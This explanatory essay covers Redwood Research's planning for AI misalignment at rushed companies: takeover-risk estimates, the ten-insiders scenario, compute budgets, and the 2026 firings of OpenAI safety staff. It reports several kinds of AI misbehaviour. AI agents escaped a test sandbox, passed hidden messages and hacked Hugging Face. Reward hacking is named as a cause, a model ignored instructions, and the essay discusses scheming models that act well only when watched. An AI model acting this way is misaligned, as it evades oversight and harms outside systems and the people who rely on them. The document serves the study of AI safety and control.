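# Redwood Research on AI safety work at companies that are rushing

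## The range of scenarios Redwood plans for

Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes, and how developers could prevent this. Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, works mainly on safety measures that AI companies could put around their own systems. Ryan Greenblatt is its chief scientist. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Greenblatt's forecasts of AI progress for 2025 ranked second for accuracy out of 413 entries. Much of the two men's writing on strategy appears in blog posts and forum discussions, and most of their numbers are personal estimates, not measurements.

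Redwood studies misalignment risk, the risk that an AI system causes serious harm by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The risk arises from how companies train these systems, first on vast amounts of text, which makes them capable, and then on examples and human ratings, which steer them towards behaviour that people want. A rater may approve an answer whose consequences the model understands better than the rater does. A model may also hide its real aims from its developers in order to pursue them later, which researchers call scheming. Such a model behaves well for as long as it expects people to be checking, and acts differently once it has real power. Ordinary tests have trouble catching scheming because a scheming model gives the same good answers under test as an honest one. Redwood worries most about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human institutions against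 human wishes.

How likely that outcome is depends partly on the technology and partly on what developers do about it. The human part is usually called political will, meaning how much a company or government will give up to reduce risk. Much of what they give up is time. A company that is ahead can use its lead time for safety work before a competitor catches up, while a company level with its rivals has almost no lead time to use. Shlegeris and Greenblatt argue that too much safety planning assumes a careful developer with a comfortable lead, and that researchers should put more work into cases where the developer is neither careful nor ahead.

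### Shlegeris's four regimes

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) sorts the possible scenarios into four regimes by the resources and support that safety work would get inside an AI company.

In the "safety case" regime, developers meet a standard that would keep the overall risk from AI minimal if every company followed it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Shlegeris usually puts the standard at less than a 1% chance that a company's AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model tries pretty hard to subvert the safety measures. He thinks some developers hope to do better than this.

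If a model trying hard to escape would succeed 5% of the time, the overall chance of escape stays below 1% only when the model is less than 20% likely to try. This assumes that no other model would escape. A developer who thinks scheming is more than 20% likely therefore needs stronger safeguards than the 5% limit alone would require.

Shlegeris doubts that companies will hold themselves to this standard under competitive pressure, though he agrees with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it is a useful hypothetical. He expects something much riskier. One possibility is the rushed reasonable developer, which takes the risk seriously but is too hurried to implement measures carefully or err on the side of caution. Another is the rushed unreasonable developer, which is hurried, poor at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. The third is existential war,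 in which the developer is fighting an enemy, perhaps a hostile nation or AI systems themselves, and regards defeat as no better than an AI takeover. A developer in that position has much less reason to be cautious, because holding back could lead to something as bad as the accident it was meant to prevent.

The distinctions matter because a safety technique that works very well in one regime can be useless in another. A protocol that slows down every engineer might suit a company with a year to spare, but a company in a race would soon drop it. Shlegeris gives the most detail on the rushed unreasonable case, describing a scenario in which ten worried employees try to reduce the risk at a company that mostly ignores it. He chose this case partly because, if powerful AI arrives soon, he thinks it pretty likely that at least some of the competing companies will show no more political will than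 this. He also thinks that people could still improve the situation substantially. He is arguing about where additional research effort should go, and he does not ask anyone to stop working on safety cases.

Even so, the most likely future is not necessarily the best one to plan for. One reader who replied to the essay pointed out that plans differ enormously in usefulness, so the best plan may be one that helps only in a minority of possible futures. Another complained of the opposite error, saying that he had argued for years that human-level AI could arrive between 2026 and 2028, but people kept planning for the 2030s because the near term was too hard to plan for. Both have a point, because choosing between regimes requires knowing how likely each one is and how much good the work could do there. Shlegeris's essay gives no numbers for either.

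### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

In October 2025, Greenblatt tried to quantify the range of scenarios. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five plans, each needing less political will than the one before.

Plan A requires strong international cooperation, which gives developers about ten years to invest heavily in safety and raise AI capabilities slowly and under control. Plan B requires only the US government, which secures one to three years of lead time for a focused safety effort. Under Plan C, no government steps in, and the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. That is too short to settle the hard questions, so the company aims to quickly hand off safety research, and the decisions that go with it, to AI systems. Greenblatt calls such a handoff "janky", meaning that the company would be trusting systems it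 had checked only roughly.

Plan D is for a company whose leadership gives safety almost no support. A small team inside the company has limited computing power, which it uses to get what safety research it can from the AI systems and to prepare for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. This is close to Shlegeris's scenario of ten employees. Under Plan E, hardly anyone is working on the problem, and the most useful thing left is to raise political will.

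Shlegeris sorts scenarios by the kind of company a safety researcher would be advising, while Greenblatt sorts them by who would make a delay possible and how long a delay they would accept. A reasonable company can therefore fall under Plan B or Plan C, depending on whether the US government helps. Greenblatt's scale does not include existential war, although a war could well destroy the cooperation that Plan A needs.

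Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. His estimate for Plan D is about 45%, according to *The current bottleneck is political will not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, who thanks Greenblatt for feedback.

A planner can use these figures to price a change in political will. The overall risk of takeover is the probability of each plan multiplied by the risk under that plan, added up over all five:

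overall risk = P(A) × risk(A) + P(B) × risk(B) + … + P(E) × risk(E)

If an effort shifts ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan D, overall risk falls by 0.10 × (0.75 − 0.45), or 3 percentage points. Shifting the same ten points from Plan D to Plan A would lower risk by 0.10 × (0.45 − 0.07), or 3.8 points, but that covers three steps on the scale, so the average step is worth less than 1.3 points. On these estimates, the step from Plan E to Plan D, from almost nobody to a small team with some computers, is worth more than twice the average step above it. It also requires far less, since it takes some hiring and part of a computing budget, while reaching Plan A takes a treaty. Greenblatt concluded that effort should go mainly into advancing Plans C and D, and he put particular weight on the people who work at AI companies and those who lead them.

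He has since become less hopeful about Plan A. In 2026 he put the risk under Plan A at about 19% (*The current bottleneck is political will not research*) and left his estimate for Plan D at about 45%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore reduce risk by 26 percentage points instead of 38, or by about 58% instead of 84%. If his older estimate for Plan E still holds, moving from Plan E to Plan D would reduce risk by 30 points, more than moving from Plan D all the way to Plan A.

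This arithmetic is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, which are one man's judgement about unprecedented events. He calls them tentative, and he revised one from 7% to 19% within a year. The ordering of the estimates is easier to believe than their sizes, since more time and more staff should reduce the risk. Whether a small team without authority would reduce it from 75% to 45% depends on what such a team could do, which critics of the ten-person scenario dispute.

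CeSIA's head draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. If political will accounts for most of the reduction in risk, people should work to increase it, and Greenblatt's framework is wrong to treat it as fixed. The criticism is fair for Plans A to D, but less so for Plan E, which is to raise political will. The essay's own evidence also shows that this work is slow. Forty current members of the US Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area), up from a handful in early 2023, and the author can name three senators who have introduced bills. The most effective persuasion method the author knows of, a ten-minute doorstep conversation, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations in the study the essay cites. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can accept the whole case for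 advocacy and still want a plan for companies that advocacy fails to persuade.

Shlegeris's view has moved in the same direction. In a remark that the CeSIA essay quotes, he recalls that five years earlier he thought solving misalignment would take some deep new insight. Now he says he can list about 40 measures, none especially hard, that would probably remove much of the problem. But he has sharply lowered his estimate of how many of these measures companies have the time or appetite to carry out.

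### What the top of the scale would take

In July 2026, *AI 2040*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, turned Plan A into a year-by-year scenario, which made it easier to see how far Plan A is from Plan D. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, describes a race to build superintelligence that ends badly. The group presents the new scenario, which Greenblatt co-wrote, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

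*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. The governments would trace existing chips through customer records and the size of the buildings that house them. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. The chips would go into data centres that each side may inspect. AI companies would keep training models there, below a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human minds. They would keep those systems in data centres built to prevent escape and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

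In the same account, Plan A lasts about a decade rather than fifty years because the authors think that is roughly the longest delay a treaty could maintain. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse, and they expect this one to do so eventually. A country that had hidden the remaining 1.5% of its chips might need somewhat more than ten years to build something decisive with them. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous model, inspectors can no longer find every project.

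*AI 2040* also redefines the plans below Plan A. In Mowshowitz's summary, Plan B now means sabotaging rival countries' projects to buy time, Plan C means using up the leader's advantage, and Plan D is a plain race to superintelligence. A new Plan S is to shut down development altogether. He thinks the world was on Plan D before Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in 2026, and mostly still is.

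Greenblatt says Plan A is unlikely to happen. He still thinks it is worth pushing for, partly because a partial version, with verification and strong transparency but little else, would help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, doubts that Plan A would work even if governments adopted it, because he thinks people and AI systems working together on alignment are likely to settle on wrong answers. He would use the attempt as a route to Plan S. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible and does not believe that superintelligence would bring anything near omnipotence.

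Lee's objection applies to every plan. If AI systems never become able to overpower human institutions, the 45% and 75% figures are wrong and the treaty is unnecessary. Soares's objection is mostly about how much the upper plans would achieve, and Greenblatt concedes part of it in his revised figure of 19%. Neither objection gives someone who shares Redwood's view of the danger a reason to neglect Plan D.

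### Planning openly for carelessness

Much of the planning assumes that political will won't be low, which is odd if low political will is so likely. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris worries about this but does not explain it. Part of the cause may be that people are less willing to express pessimism in public, so the published literature could lean towards optimism even if every researcher privately held a gloomier view.

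The CeSIA essay describes a silence of this kind among policy organisations. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would reject the whole submission. CeSIA declined to sign, but had earlier taken the page about risks off its own website. The episode concerns advocacy, not technical planning, but it shows that people who privately worry about catastrophe will leave it out of a public document for tactical reasons.

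One moral objection to Redwood's approach is that publishing undemanding safety plans for careless companies gives those companies an excuse. They can adopt the measures, point to the experts who designed them and keep racing.

In a 2023 talk, Shlegeris described what a company might do if it were close to building AI powerful enough to transform the world. If the company held back, a less careful rival might cause a disaster, but if it used its AI freely, the AI might seize power. He proposed a middle course in which the company would use AI systems to help people judge the model's answers. It would also stage what would look to the model like real chances to do something catastrophic, and see whether it took them.

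In a note he later added to the transcript, he regretted the tone. He estimated a 10–20% chance of AI takeover if companies followed a plan like this and deployed such systems within ten years, and he called imposing that risk on the world totally unacceptable. He said he had lost sight of this partly because his own estimates used to be much higher and partly because he spent so much time arguing with people whose estimates still were. Conversations with Greenblatt and with Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for AI companies, changed his mind. He now wrote that the plan made sense only for developers already in dire circumstances, which would result from a massive failure of coordination, and that almost any company in that position should put much of its effort into finding an alternative to deployment. He thought people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for an overall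 risk of 1%, by spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year and by demanding much better arguments that a system is safe.

He did not withdraw the plan, because he still expected companies to do something even riskier. He described his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they are in, and left it to others to make the bad situations less likely.

The note shows that Greenblatt isn't complacent. It does less to prevent companies from using his plan as an excuse, since a company can adopt the measures and leave out the warning, and a researcher can't stop it. Publishing the risk alongside the plan gives some protection, because a company that cited Greenblatt's Plan D in its defense would also be citing a 45% chance of AI takeover.

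## Ten concerned employees inside a careless company

*Ten people on the inside*, which Shlegeris published in January 2025, describes a company where only ten employees are really worried about misalignment. The company's leaders occasionally talk about the dangers of artificial general intelligence, but they don't take misalignment very seriously, and scheming perhaps least of all.

Shlegeris imagines the company as a "do-ocracy", like many startups, where people can mostly go ahead with what they want to do. The ten can therefore start safety projects without much permission. But they have little political capital, so they can't win a dispute with another team or delay a product. The company keeps them only as long as firing them is more trouble than leaving them alone, and their measures have to use few resources and cause little inconvenience to everyone else.

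Within those limits, they would try to do much the same things as a responsible company. They can collect concrete evidence of danger, which might persuade colleagues to accept more cost and delay. They can also install measures that make it harder for an AI system to escape or do other serious harm, and do alignment research aimed at a model that people could hand decisions to with as little worry as possible. One reader thought a very irresponsible company might stop the ten from publishing evidence of risk, or even from gathering it. The reader added that the company might distrust evidence from anywhere else, and did not know how to weigh these two considerations.

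Their priorities also depend on the rest of the industry. If the careless company is one of several equals, Shlegeris thinks the ten should concentrate on preventing it from causing a catastrophe, because people at other companies can do the research that benefits everyone. If it is the clear leader, the more careful companies behind it should perhaps do research that the leader can adopt, even if that means doing less to make their own systems safer.

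Shlegeris concludes that ten such people are much better than none. He thinks they could substantially reduce the risk from their company if they were very thoughtful, and he wants every major developer to have at least a few. The essay doesn't argue for this at length, but the scenario suggests two reasons. A company where nobody is looking for signs of scheming won't adopt a technique for catching it. A small team inside the company also gives worried outsiders someone to work with, and Shlegeris expects there to be far more worried people outside the company than inside it during the dangerous period.

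### Whether ten people could get anything done

Several readers doubted that the ten would have this much influence. A commenter called Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, thought a well-selected group might accomplish something but that ten random safety researchers probably wouldn't accomplish much. He saw no reason to assume that the company would have the right ten. A reply mostly agreed, saying that at least some of them would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which is unusual among AI safety people though not unknown. A smaller group with those skills may therefore be worth more than ten excellent researchers without them.

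Another commenter worried that the company would keep information from flowing between teams. The ten then couldn't audit risky projects themselves and would have to persuade someone on each team to do it. Rohin replied that information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless the organisation actively works to prevent this, so a company wouldn't need to restrict it deliberately. He bet that most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would agree. If he is right, the ten would face this obstacle even under friendly managers.

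*How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post by Buck Shlegeris and Anders, estimates that being a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive. The estimate is a guess by Shlegeris, who drafted the post. If he is right, the ten would know a good deal about their company but still miss details of particular projects, which an auditor may need.

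The commenter who raised the problem of information flow had two further worries, which the replies leave unanswered. One was that the company might decide that people concerned about misalignment constantly cause trouble and stop hiring them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (2026), an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make talented people harder to hire and keep. That fear gives companies a reason to hesitate, but it protects the ten employees only while the company needs a lot of talented people.

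The commenter also worried that the ten employees might keep their jobs but soon lose access to the dangerous work. If AI systems do most of the research, a company could develop superintelligence in secret with a small trusted group, either because its leaders fear leaks or because they want to seize power. Buck and Anders expect a similar problem for people outside the company. A company whose AI systems have put it well ahead of its rivals would be under less pressure to release them, so outsiders would learn less just when the information mattered most. A small safety team that plans to wait for the critical period should therefore find out early whether it will have access to the work then.

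### Staying or resigning

One reader asked whether the essay implied that fewer safety staff should quit leading companies in protest. Shlegeris answered that he had talked to many people who left because they thought their company was not cautious enough, but that he wouldn't usually call their departures protest. Most had not directly criticised their employers afterwards. They had mainly found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. He usually advises such people against leaving if the company has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills.

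He makes an exception for Anthropic, where he thinks one more concerned employee adds much less because many people would try to put reasonable safety techniques in place anyway. Working there can still make sense, especially for someone whose research other companies could adopt. By this reasoning, a safety researcher should often prefer the company with the worse reputation, though that is uncomfortable to recommend to someone already miserable at such a company.

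Commenters also disagreed about why people had left. One, Zac, thought that only one or two had quit to protest poor safety policies, and that none of those had seen staying as a viable option. Another counted around six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when announcing their departures. A former OpenAI employee said that distrust of the leadership had been a significant factor in leaving, but bad safety policies had not. If policy had been the reason, they said, they would first have checked what security measures OpenAI had and objected to them internally.

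One commenter cited the departures as evidence against Shlegeris. People who quit had seen the company from inside and presumably knew that safety staff can make models safer, so their leaving suggests they didn't expect to succeed. That is some evidence, but people also quit because a job is exhausting, even when it is useful. Another participant thought staying was viable for someone willing to put up with an unpleasant workplace and concentrate on getting safety measures installed.

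Those who leave give up less information than they might expect. Buck and Anders estimate that an outsider who could see about 2.5 months ahead would be as well informed, for safety purposes, as an employee. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten, but competition has since shortened such delays. The main things outsiders still miss are how companies train their models to behave well and how particular managers react to evidence of misalignment. If the estimate is right, the main reason to stay is the chance to change what the company does.

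### The dismissals at OpenAI

Shlegeris's premise that firing the ten would be more trouble than tolerating them was already open to doubt when he wrote it. In April 2024 OpenAI had fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). He disputed the charge, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. On 1 October 2026 the company also fired two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a program manager on the safety team, Jasmine Wang.

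All three had been pressing for more cooperation on safety between companies, and two worked closely with outsiders. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Balesni wanted companies to promise not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Current models write out much of their reasoning as they work, which can show investigators why a model did something. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal to keep that reasoning readable, and Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI before helping to write a similar one.

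On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes how security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to an outside researcher to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired them in simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, who has since left Redwood for METR, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

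OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it has not said publicly what it was. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings.

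The three fired researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak, whose job was to communicate with METR, says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had done so. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and which she had asked it to remove nearly a year earlier. OpenAI's spokeswoman says the access itself was not a problem. Balesni first said that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. He later wrote on X that part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation by sleep-deprived people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* (2026).

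Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person, yet the meetings all took place at the same hour. The timing is weak evidence, since an employer finishing a leak investigation might well schedule the meetings together. OpenAI also had some general reason to worry about conversations with outside researchers. In the May post, Shlegeris writes that people he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important secrets. None of this shows that Korbak, Balesni or Wang leaked anything, and OpenAI has published no evidence that they did.

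The case is an imperfect test of the ten-person scenario because these three were outspoken. On 10 September, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The three also wanted limits on how the company designs its models, a much bigger demand than the ten would make.

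Even so, the dismissals expose a weakness in Shlegeris's plan. The ten are supposed to make up for their small numbers with outside help, and OpenAI's investigators went looking for such contacts. If OpenAI's account is right, the ten would need to be extremely careful about how they talk to their allies, and if the researchers' account is right, they might be dismissed however careful they were. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would help a small safety team more than most, since losing even one person over a misunderstanding would seriously weaken it.

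### Public departures and quiet work

David Robinson left OpenAI by choice around the same time. He had spent three and a half years there, led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met there had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as the view of one faction. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, said the core of Robinson's criticism was correct. The company replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to Mint's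 *'No place to grow artificial minds'* (2026).

A resignation at Anthropic seems to have had more effect. In September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, quit, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Soon afterwards Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the idea of "pacing" the most advanced AI research, and Mowshowitz calls Coxon the tipping point.

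But Coxon's warning drew on work others had done inside companies. He resigned days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, which he described as a shock. That report depended on OpenAI opening its records and on employees such as Korbak working with the investigators. Over the summer, Wang and other staff had also signed a letter calling for an international slowdown. Coxon may have persuaded the two chief executives to say publicly what some of their employees had been urging for months, but the order of events can't show how much was due to him and how much to the attack.

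The more concrete changes are even harder to credit to resignations. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it found that the model frequently ignored instructions, which required people inside the company to test it. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, though not to the designs of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, and METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. These arrangements followed public pressure and long private discussion.

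During the same weeks, the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies' safety practices, and six technology companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House. AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers over the preceding summer, so officials had little need for a resignation letter to know that something was wrong.

Wiblin argues that criticism has achieved a lot for little effort, partly because many people at these companies want to do the right thing. He gives the example of Anthropic, which had been privately circulating a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Secretary, through a single court, could halt the training of a dangerous model. After heavy criticism online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the section that overrides state laws. But when Wiblin wrote in November, the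 company had still not agreed to let states halt training themselves. He urges Anthropic's employees to keep objecting, which they can do without resigning.

Each resignation from a team of ten would remove a tenth of the company's safety effort, and each person can resign as a warning only once. Resigning might be worth it if the team had found something the public urgently needed to know, or if the company had already shut the team out of the work that mattered. A researcher who can still get safety measures installed would give up more by leaving.

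## What to do with a small budget and no authority

Ten employees who stay at a careless company can install only the safety measures the company will tolerate. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris says a measure must use little computing power, because the team controls little of the company's supply. It must also have low compliance overhead, meaning that it causes almost no extra work for employees outside the safety team. He expects the company to roll back any measure that makes other people's jobs harder.

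Under the second test, a measure can be complicated as long as only the team has to deal with the complications. The ten could spend months on an elaborate experiment to find out whether a model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking, because nobody else would have to understand the experiment. A rule that every engineer must rate the danger of each task before giving it to an AI system would take only an afternoon to write, but it would fail the test because hundreds of busy people would have to follow it. Redwood's research on AI control, which aims to limit the harm AI systems could do even if they were scheming, suits the ten partly because a single team can handle most of the complexity of many, though not all, control techniques.

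### How much computing power they would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, an equal split would give the ten only 1%. A participant in the discussion had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the figure. This participant expected many of the team's projects to look reasonable to colleagues for more than one reason. For example, a model tuned to give forecasts and advice could be useful to managers who have no interest in misalignment.

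Rohin, the commenter who drew on his experience at Google, also started from 1% but lowered it for two reasons. Safety researchers need less computing power than teams that make models more capable. Their projects are also presumably worth less to the company than its other researchers' work, since otherwise those researchers would have switched to them. He arrived at about 0.3%, and thought even a well-chosen group of ten would get something closer to 1% than to 3%.

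Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its former Superalignment team, and said that OpenAI then withdrew the promise. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had obtained up to that point, over four years, which averages 5% of that stock per year. Three percent of a company's yearly supply is more than that once the yearly supply reaches 1.7 times the original stock.

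At a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, the three estimates would come to $300 million, $100 million and $30 million. A rushed company seems unlikely to give $300 million to people working on a problem it doesn't care about. But Rohin did not think the disagreement mattered much, because he believed a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. That is plausible for tests on existing models, but less so for experiments that require training large new ones.

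### Whether a useful measure can leave colleagues alone

Rohin objected most to the second test. He argued that almost no useful measures leave everyone else's work unchanged, because the systems behind a large company's products are complicated and operate under many constraints. Even finding out how another team's system works means bothering that team. A second commenter agreed, adding that people at such a company move on as soon as something barely works, and that anyone who wants to change it later has to offer a benefit that makes up for the risk of breaking it.

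Defenders of the essay replied that Rohin was relying too much on Google as an example, since its production systems are more complicated than most. They also expected the ten to work mainly on AI systems the company uses internally, where there are fewer customers and laws to worry about. Rohin then partly conceded. He could imagine the team reviewing internal use of AI after the fact, which would make some people's work harder but probably not by much. He thought it would help if the review also produced analysis the company wanted.

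Neither side ended up arguing for measures that cause colleagues no inconvenience at all. Shlegeris had asked for measures that are very easy to comply with, and Rohin accepted that a small nuisance could survive if it came with something useful. Another commenter suggested choosing safety measures that also improve the main product, such as ones that catch jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to break its rules. This is probably the best answer to Rohin, but it would pull the team towards problems that customers notice and away from ones they don't, such as a scheming model that behaves well in front of them.

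### Evidence of risk, and what OpenAI did with it

The ten could gain a bigger budget and some authority if they found evidence that changed their managers' minds. In August 2024, Shlegeris asked whether catching an AI trying to escape would make developers slow down. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* argues that planners have to allow for developers who knowingly deploy scheming models, and even for the extreme case where evidence of scheming has no direct value. But it also says that such a developer would plausibly at least devote a much larger share of its resources to the problem.

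In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had set up AI agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for each other, and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary cause was reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

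OpenAI slowed down by pausing reinforcement learning training for its latest models intended for release and moving staff to security and alignment. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run, and it acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. In September a configuration error gave another research model limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also shelved the public release of Astra 6.1, the model that had ignored instructions in OpenAI's own tests.

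This counts against the bleakest reading of Shlegeris's question, but the ten could not rely on getting the same response. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not deal with the matter quietly. Earlier warnings were easier to overlook. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents caused an outage, and OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so they never decided to ignore the danger. But a small team with private evidence could easily end up in the same position as the team that noticed the message board in May.

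The July evidence also showed behaviour that a company can hope to fix. OpenAI has responded to the cheating by rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible and training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. A company that caught a model scheming would have more trouble telling whether such training had worked, because the model might only have learned to hide its aims better.

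One reader of Shlegeris's essay suggested combining concrete evidence with whistle-blowing or anonymous leaks, which might get around managers who won't listen. OpenAI's later search for a leaker suggests how this could harm the rest of the team.

### Safety measures that are ready when the company wants them

The ten can also use the incident to help choose which measures to install. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of AI for coding, but not the hacking tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat flattering, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident. In a separate test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its ordinary ChatGPT product could make models over 100 times less likely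 to attack infrastructure.

A small team may achieve more by finding places where existing protections don't apply than by inventing new ones. Somebody else has already paid to develop the existing protections, and colleagues are used to them. Colleagues may still resist extending them. OpenAI, for example, had deliberately reduced the safeguards on its hacking tests to see what the models could do, and the employees running the tests would have had a reasonable argument against restoring the safeguards.

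After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Some research was slow to restart under the new rules, and some had to wait for further upgrades. A team of ten could not have imposed those rules in June, but such a team can get a measure working on a small scale, so that managers can adopt it when a crisis makes them willing to accept the inconvenience.

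Another commenter suggested that if the ten have little hope of making things go well, they can still look for ways to prevent the outcomes that seem exceptionally bad.

### Alignment research and the handoff

The ten could also do alignment research that prepares for handing the work off to AI systems. AI companies expect these systems to do much of the research. Otherwise, they fear that humanity will get "left in the dust", as Greenblatt puts it in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, once AI systems are improving their own successors. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. He is more hopeful about building a model that is as good at alignment research as its human colleagues and that they trust to do it well, which he considers a much easier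 task.

Greenblatt told Transformer that training discourages models from pointing out flaws in their own work, because they would lose reward for doing so. Such a model might report that its alignment research had succeeded when it had not. A large company could ask many people to check the work, but the ten people would have to choose which results to check.

In January 2025, the same month as Shlegeris's essay, Redwood researcher Joshua Clymer published a plan for a responsible developer. It also relies on AI systems to help align their successors, as do the plans of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But a responsible developer can decide how the whole company uses its AI systems, so it could stop most work on capabilities at the critical moment and put those systems to work on alignment. The ten would control only their own small share of the company's computing power.

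Even companies that publish such plans may not carry them out. Most of the many researchers they already employ work on making AI more capable, and the companies could easily divide human-level AI systems in the same way. A company whose nearest rival is a few months behind will have the same reason as today to say that it can't stop. The companies could answer that current systems are far from dangerous, and that they would change their priorities as the danger approached. OpenAI's decision to move staff to safety work after July gives this answer a little support, though it took a break-in at another company to prompt the move.

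A small share of research effort might also be enough for alignment. Suppose a company devotes 5% of its effort to alignment and the rest to capabilities, and AI systems then multiply all of it by a hundred without anyone changing the budget. The ratio would remain 19 to 1, and the outcome would depend on which problem was harder. Alignment could catch up somewhat if capabilities research ran short of chips first. A larger share would still improve the odds.

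This makes the dispute over computing power more important for the ten than it first appears. AIs that do research run on chips, so a team's share of the chips is roughly its share of the AI workforce. If a company could run the equivalent of 100,000 AI researchers, 3% of the chips would give the team 3,000 of them and 0.3% would give it 300. Rohin may be right that 0.3% is enough for useful safety work today, but it seems much less likely to be enough for the kind of handoff a small team would prepare under Greenblatt's Plan D.

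### When one careless company leads, and when several are level

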